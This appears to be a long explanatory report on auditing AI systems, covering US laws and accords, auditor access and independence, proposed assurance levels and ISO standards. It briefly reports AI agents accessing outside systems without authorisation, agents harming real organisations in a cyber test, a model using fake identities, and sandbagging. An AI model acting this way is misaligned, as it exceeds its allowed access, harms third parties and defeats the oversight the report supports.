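New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote in the city. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

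The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. When a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

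American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a discrimination claim. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, from under 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools didn't influence decisions enough to count. The law leaves that decision to the employer, and an outsider can't tell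 an exempt employer from one that is ignoring its duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

The city's enforcement has not resolved this uncertainty. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department.

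The Comptroller's cases are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so the gap between one and 17 must come from how they reviewed them. Relying on complaints also works poorly here, because an applicant who never received a notice may not know that a tool was involved. Other legislators could learn that an audit requirement needs a public list of the tools it covers, or at least a duty to explain why a tool is exempt.

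### State laws on frontier models

American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

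Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026). The law sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. Because the outside audit is annual, a developer that releases several models a year could put most of them into use between audits, with only its own check before each release.

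Two other states, California and Virginia, have begun with laws about auditors, none of which requires developers to commission an audit. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would check developers' safety work. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors, which might lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports mandatory audits, advised on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones, so its account is better evidence of what the laws contain than of how well they will work.

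### Early access for the federal government

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic and Microsoft's president each calling the order an important step, while Senator Ted Cruz responded that it was now "Congress's turn" to act.

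But the government can pressure developers in other ways. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but developers who saw these interventions may not feel free to refuse early access. Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice, which seems fair for the largest companies.

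In August the leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish it and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about that. In early November the administration was still refusing to release details, according to The Information. This secrecy is a serious defect in a process meant to work like an audit, because companies outside the meeting can't prepare for criteria they haven't read, and the public can't tell what it means when a model completes the process.

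### Bills in Congress

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law in the same week as the executive order. As Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the proposal would require government evaluation before release but would not let the government block the release. The developer would still decide whether to release the system, knowing that officials had seen the results.

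Members of Congress have since proposed stronger powers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main proposals on 4 December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer would have to do:

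- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms to third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

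Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would bar the release of any advanced model that hasn't passed the pre-release check. None of the three is law. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

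The text commits each company that trains and deploys frontier models to "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows its wording closely:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
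2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The passage on hacking responds to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

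The third layer is a governance audit, in which an external auditor examines the company's controls. It could find that a company's monitoring works as designed without judging whether a particular model is safe to release. The accord doesn't require a pre-deployment audit, so a release doesn't have to wait for the auditor's report. The four layers could still prevent harm, because a company that discovers broken monitoring during training can repair it before launch.

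The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did write that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump later set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to continue the work, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

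The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the list. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. (The December list names SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place.)

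The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the existing deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably use. Each company will write those standards itself. An auditor hired early could help make them measurable, but would then face the same conflict of interest as one who advises on a system's design.

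### Who counts as an auditor under the accord

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not say what qualifications the third layer's assessors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could keep the same promise, and both announce that an independent auditor had found their controls to be working, after assessments of very different quality. One might give a specialist team a broad remit, while the other might hire the firm that had designed its controls to look at a few of them.

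Schellman sells the kind of AI assurance that stricter rules would favour, as Desai's article discloses. The gap is still real, and readers can confirm it in the third layer. That layer's phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves unclear whether the company must commission an audit against criteria or could satisfy the accord with a set of tests.

The closest thing to a reply came before the complaint, in October, when Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the task force may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The signatories had already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump also spoke of creating a 10-person board to police AI safety, but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).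 A self-regulatory body could define a qualified auditor, but its members would include the companies under audit. Under California's register, a state agency would at least control the list of permitted auditors.

Even with better definitions, a rule that names the auditor and the deadline can still leave the auditor to work out what to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

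### The rules side by side

The third row of this table would apply to the hypothetical clinic's tool if it went on sale in the EU as a medical device. In the United States, none of these rules would cover the tool, but federal medical-device law might.

| System | Rule | Who checks | Binding? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit (EU) | AI Act | The provider | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
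| Biometric systems (EU) | AI Act | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied recognised standards | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (EU) | AI Act and product law | Usually a notified body | Yes | 2 August 2028; product law applies already |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (EU) | AI Act; code of practice | The developer; outside evaluators under the code | Act yes, code no | 2 August 2025 |
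| Hiring and promotion tools (New York City) | Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, every year | Yes | July 2023 |
| Frontier models (California) | SB 53 | The developer, which publishes its assessments | Yes | January 2026 |
| Frontier models (Illinois) | SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Yes | Passed in 2026 |
| Frontier models (US) | Executive order | The federal government | No | June 2026 |
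| Frontier models of six companies | White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | No | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

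## Who audits, and what they are allowed to see

Before an AI system is released, an auditor depends on what the company agrees to show. So before testing starts, whoever commissions the audit has to decide who will do it and what they may examine. These decisions affect each other, because a company will show its own employees files that it would never show an outsider.

### Employees, outside firms and governments

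A company pays its own audit team and decides which findings to release, so a buyer who reads a favourable summary can't tell whether managers softened it. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit teams, even those separate from the product teams, are too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

An outside firm brings methods it has developed on other systems, and it often specialises. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Charities and AI developers provide most of the money for this work. What the firm can say in public depends on its contract with the developer, which the two usually negotiate in private. Some developers don't reveal who tested their models. Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

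Taxpayers fund government testers, so the testers don't need money from the companies they audit. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than any of the non-profit evaluators. Governments may also know things that companies don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts that outside testing can be particularly helpful in classified fields where a developer lacks data or expertise. But classified knowledge is the hardest to publish, and most governments release little about their evaluations. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK institute for publishing a relatively large amount.

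The Forum describes three jobs a company may give outside assessors. They may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods. They may run different tests to see whether the developer's conclusions hold up. Or they may supply extra staff and expertise for the developer's testing, which the Forum acknowledges is less about evaluating safety claims. A company could truthfully announce that third parties took part in its testing even if they did only this last job, so it helps to ask which job they were given.

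No government institute is likely to test the hypothetical clinic's message tool, although a notified body might have to assess it as a medical device. The clinic's cheapest option would be to ask the company for its internal test results and hire an outside auditor to repeat the most important tests.

### What each kind of access can support

An auditor with the most basic access uses the public product as any customer would. This is enough to prove that a fault exists, for example that a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, without seeing the code. But failing to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none, because the auditor can try relatively few inputs and doesn't know which version or settings are in use. Before release there is no public product, so the auditor would have to use a demonstration or an earlier version.

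A programming interface (API) lets the auditor's software send the system thousands of inputs at a time and record the outputs. The auditor can then measure rates, such as how often the invented clinic's tool, with particular settings, misses an urgent message.

Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have faced very low query limits, models that changed partway through a test, and providers that switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy. An auditor who doesn't notice such a switch will evaluate the wrong model.

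Many developers add safeguards to a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If a protected model doesn't help with a cyberattack, the auditor can't tell whether it lacked the skill or the safeguards stopped it. To find out, the auditor needs to switch off the filters and test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The results are evidence of how much harm the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards.

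Such tests can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave AI agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Testers ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Auditors who ask for a model without safeguards should therefore expect questions about their own security.

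"White-box" access covers all of a model's internals, including the weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while producing an answer. "Grey-box" access gives a partial view, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. Internals can help with questions that outputs alone can't settle, such as whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A sandbagging model's answers look like those of a weaker model, but its internal activity might reveal the sandbagging.

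Training records can show whether the auditor's test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. They can also support claims about models the auditor hasn't seen. In compute accounting, the auditor tracks how a company used its computing power and looks for use that its declared projects don't account for. A large unexplained amount might indicate an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors with less access will probably have to rely on the company's own statements.

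Staff interviews can show how people made decisions, as the interviews about the document-tagging tool did. At an AI company, an auditor might ask whether anyone had ever overruled the release checklist, then check the answers against the decision records. Without those records, interviews support only weak claims, because people forget and may want to protect their employer.

These kinds of access can't all be ranked from least to most. White-box access includes everything that grey-box and API access provide, but a company could open its records and offer interviews without revealing any model internals. The invented software company would have to take this approach because it doesn't have the underlying model's weights. It could still show the auditor the instructions it gives the model.

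In January 2026, few outside evaluators of frontier models had much more than API access. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals, and rarely had access to an unreleased model for more than a few weeks before launch.

### Why companies limit access, and some remedies

Companies have several reasons to limit what auditors see. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests exactly might expose trade secrets or need technical infrastructure that the developer can't share securely. It would also take a lot of time and computing power. Documents that explain safeguards in detail could help someone defeat them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access than they have now, but they accept many of these concerns and add legal ones. Privacy law protects some datasets, and export controls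 may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

These are good reasons to control how an auditor works but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether, because other industries have dealt with similar problems. Before a merger, the buyer's representatives often examine the other company's secrets in a "clean room", an isolated place for reading them. Those representatives stay out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could likewise have auditors work on its premises or on monitored, company-issued computers. It could also split the work so that no single auditor sees everything, though somebody would then have to check that nothing was left out.

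A trusted reader can help when the public can't see a whole document. METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of one developer's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't. Auditors can add unique "canary" text to the questions, which may later reveal that a model was trained on them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off area inside a processor, could run the auditor's tests on the company's model without revealing the tests to the company or the model to the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in production.

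*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, goes further than on-site access. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. GovAI argues that this would allow deeper examination and tighter security, but evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may start to think like them. GovAI's recommendations would reduce that risk somewhat by requiring evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and giving them a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

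If a company still refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the missing evidence against the company, as auditors in other fields do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build frontier models. The levels describe how certain an audit's findings are, not how well the company did. A high-level audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible.

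| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of API tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
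| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | The auditors repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The auditors can see every major training run, and computing records show no secret ones above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
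| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | The company has kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor relies on the company's own statements. Suppose a company ran ten safety tests and reported only the three with the best results. An AAL-1 auditor, who sees little beyond the model and a few documents, would probably not find out. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads its internal records and talks to staff in several departments, so the seven unreported tests would be much harder to hide. This auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers will get.

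Neither of these levels is designed to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditors. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a small chance of cheating is unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues compare it with verifying an arms control treaty and suggest that it could one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

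The scale is a proposal, and its boundaries are still loose. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other industries, but they include it because it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

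They also offer rough cost estimates, which they say carry "very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading AI developer but far too high for the invented clinic. The clinic's auditor could still use the most useful part of the scale by stating, next to every conclusion, how they reached it and what they might have missed.

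### Forecasts and practice by late 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, since evaluators had already run early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready in early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

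By autumn, normal practice seems to have fallen behind this forecast. GovAI wrote in September that outside evaluators still mostly tested frontier models through external interfaces before deployment, which is closer to AAL-1. A company may have completed a deeper audit without publishing it. The chief executives of frontier companies had committed to hosting embedded assessments, which could reach AAL-2 or beyond if evaluators get the same access as employees, but GovAI was still urging developers to begin. The six companies in the White House accord had until the end of December just to hire an external auditor, so AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely.

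### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the organisation under audit pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. AEF-1, a standard drawn up by a forum of AI evaluators, requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues cite it to support a rule that the fee must not depend on the results. They add that this rule isn't enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work, or access to the next model, depends on favourable findings.

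A company that can choose its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Standard contract terms would make this harder by guaranteeing every auditor the same minimum access and reporting rights. Publishing each audit's terms would also help, because readers could see when a company had agreed to an unusually narrow audit.

Auditors who also sell consulting to the companies they audit have a further conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design, and it risked losing its consulting fees as well as its audit fee if it upset Enron. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep auditing and consulting strictly separate.

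Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. A long ban might leave too few auditors, since perhaps only a few hundred people worldwide assess the safety of frontier models full-time. Many experts also own shares in the companies that build these models. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors would be barred from holding direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose theirs.

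The small number of frontier developers makes another common safeguard hard to apply. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm with six equal clients would get almost 17% from each. It could stay under the limit by also auditing other kinds of AI company, or regulators could set a higher limit.

The more radical solution is for someone else to pay. Insurers are a promising candidate because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Other possibilities are a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, and payments from large customers in high-stakes fields. Brundage and colleagues list these options without recommending any, since there is little evidence about how well they work, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

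In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still described safety claims as relying entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors chosen by the companies. "Entirely" is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models, though they too need the companies' consent. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, so that assessors would no longer depend on the companies for either.

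### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

Accreditation would give buyers some evidence that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus further certificates in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still help with technical analysis, which would let newcomers learn the work.

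A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it, so Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors". They base the idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals. An AI version would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious violations. For example, it might give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether they reached the same conclusion. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members so that no one country controls it.

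Some of those who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which might well win more business under such a system. The history of financial auditing only partly supports the idea. The accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for carelessness and box-ticking, which suggests oversight can expose poor work without ending it.

Liability could also keep good auditors away. An evaluation firm with 20 employees might face a ruinous lawsuit if it approved a model that later caused harm, so it could sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

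### The dispute over British access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic had restricted the model, which it designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries as quickly as possible. The British Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

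The timing looked awkward for Anthropic because the institute had recently found an earlier model, Mythos 5, using fake identities in a cyber test (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency*, 2026). Anthropic hadn't explained why it left the institute out, and it hadn't linked the decision to that finding.

Another explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the aim was to make US systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with Jones's report that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra in early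 September, unless US officials had already finished testing it.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a British official confirmed the story. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the White House request to cover these models. If it did, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

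The US soon reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access and said that the UK had worked closely with the US to achieve this. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he also warned, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

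The American argument has some force, because if a new model is good at finding security flaws, it makes sense to repair the flaws in important systems before more people get the model. But the request also shut out one of the most experienced testers when its findings could have done the most good. The institute could not insist on access, because the companies had only ever granted it voluntarily.

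### What to settle in the contract

A private buyer can make access a condition of the purchase, but a contract can't override a government order. The invented clinic would need a contract that binds both the auditor and the software company. GovAI lists seven things to decide in an embedded assessment: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Most of them apply to smaller audits too, and the clinic could turn them into the following questions.

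- What exactly will the auditor examine? The contract should name the version of the tool and of the language model underneath it.
- What access will the auditor have, and how can they get more? A strange test result might make them want logs that nobody thought of at the start.
- When will the work begin, and how long will it take? If the launch date is already fixed, the parties should agree what happens when the audit runs late.
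- Who chooses the tests? The clinic can set the acceptance criteria, but the company shouldn't be able to limit the auditor to methods that it prefers.
- May the company see the test messages, keep them or use them for training? If it may, the clinic won't be able to trust a retest with the same messages.
- Who pays, and when? The fee should be the same whether the tool passes or fails.
- What other work has the auditor done for the company, and do they own shares in it?
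- Who will receive the full report, and what may the auditor publish?
- Whom should the auditor tell if they discover an immediate danger to patients? Waiting for the final report could be too late.
- How will the parties settle disagreements? The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, but no power to rewrite the conclusions.
- What happens if the company, its supplier or a government withdraws access halfway through? The auditor should be free to report that this happened and to list the questions it left unanswered.

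## Choosing standards and turning them into pass marks

Once the auditor has access, they need criteria. Birhane and colleagues found that auditors' expectations range from a vague set of AI principles to an exact performance threshold. Most AI standards are closer to the vague end. An auditor can use them to decide which qualities to examine and how to measure them, but somebody still has to set the pass mark.

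### Sorting the standards by what they judge

In July 2026 the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. No audit needs all of them, and the quickest way to shorten the list is to check what each standard is meant to assess, since a supplier may advertise a standard for running a company as if it were one for testing a product.

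| What it judges | Document | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Published |
| The bodies that certify such organisations | ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Published |
| The quality of an AI product | ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Published; second edition in draft |
| The same qualities, with ways to measure them | ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 | Published; revision under way |
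| Data | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published, with parts still being added |
| The robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Published, with parts still being added |
| Performance at tasks such as classification | ISO/IEC 4213 | In development; an older specification, TS 4213:2022, covers classification |
| Testing in general | ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development |
| The handling of risk | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023 |

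The letters in a document's name show its status. At ISO, NP means a proposal for a new project, AWI an approved project, CD a committee draft, and DIS or FDIS a later draft. TS marks a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and TR a technical report, which contains only information. In Europe, "pr" before "EN" marks a draft. Within a document, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an auditor can fail a company only on the sentences with "shall".

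Auditors need to check the publication status of each part of a standards series separately. The Luxembourg list includes the 24029 series among the published standards, but Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, was in a final ballot until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). An audit contract should therefore name the part and the year.

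### What a management-system certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, but it inspects the organisation and not its product. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifying bodies, so a certificate from a body that follows it is better evidence of a competent inspection.

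Suppose the invented software company has a 42001 certificate. It has a procedure for setting accuracy targets, records showing that it followed the procedure, and a manager who reviews the results. All of this could be in order even if the target were to catch only 70% of urgent messages. A tool that just met this target would miss 60 of the clinic's 200 urgent messages every month, and the company could keep its certificate. The certificate also might not cover the team that built the tool, so a buyer should read its statement of scope.

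Another problem is that the company may be managing risks to itself rather than to patients. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre observed that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. A late reply could be a minor business risk to the software company but a grave risk to the patient.

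According to ETUC, the European standards committee doesn't intend ISO/IEC 42001 to support the AI Act. In early 2026, though, the committee was consulting on whether to adopt 42001 as a European standard. If it does, a 42001 certificate may carry the letters "EN" without helping a provider prove that it complies with the Act.

The certificate is still useful in a governance audit. A certified company is more likely to have change records and named people responsible for faults, so the auditor can spend less time looking for them.

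### Quality words for a product

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of the qualities that an AI product can have. It builds on ISO/IEC 25010, the model for ordinary software. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* explains that the AI version adds six qualities and redefines "functional correctness", because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A message classifier that gets one message in 50 wrong may be doing well, whereas a payroll program that made errors at that rate would have a bug. The classifier's users therefore need to know how often it is wrong and on which messages. According to ISO, AI also has a separate model because an AI system may respond differently to the same input and its behaviour can change over time.

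This table follows the draft second edition:

| Quality | Added or changed for AI | A question about the invented clinic's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functional adaptability; functional correctness (redefined) | Does it mark the messages that need a same-day reply? |
| Performance efficiency | Environmental sustainability | Can it keep up on a Monday morning, and how much energy does it use? |
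| Compatibility | – | Does it work alongside the clinic's patient records software? |
| Interaction capability | User controllability; transparency | Can a nurse remove a wrong mark? |
| Reliability | Robustness | Does it go on working week after week, even on messages full of spelling mistakes? |
| Security | Intervenability | Are the messages private, and can staff stop the tool if it goes wrong? |
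| Maintainability | – | Can the company repair one fault without causing another? |
| Flexibility | – | Will it still work if the clinic changes its messaging system? |
| Safety | – | Could its mistakes injure a patient? |

According to IEC (2023), the model is meant to provide consistent terms and to let people check whether their requirements are complete. The second purpose is probably more useful to an auditor. If the invented clinic had thought only about missed messages, going through the table would show that nobody had asked whether a nurse could remove a wrong mark. Each quality is a matter of degree, and the model doesn't specify how much is enough. Its companion, TS 25058, contains measures for these qualities, and ISO is preparing a new edition of that too.

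The 2023 edition of 25059 remains the one to cite until the second edition is out. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* gives July 2027 as the planned publication date for the new European version. The second edition will rename "usability" to "interaction capability" and "portability" to "flexibility", so an auditor who mixes the editions could end up with two names for the same quality.

### Data, tests and risk

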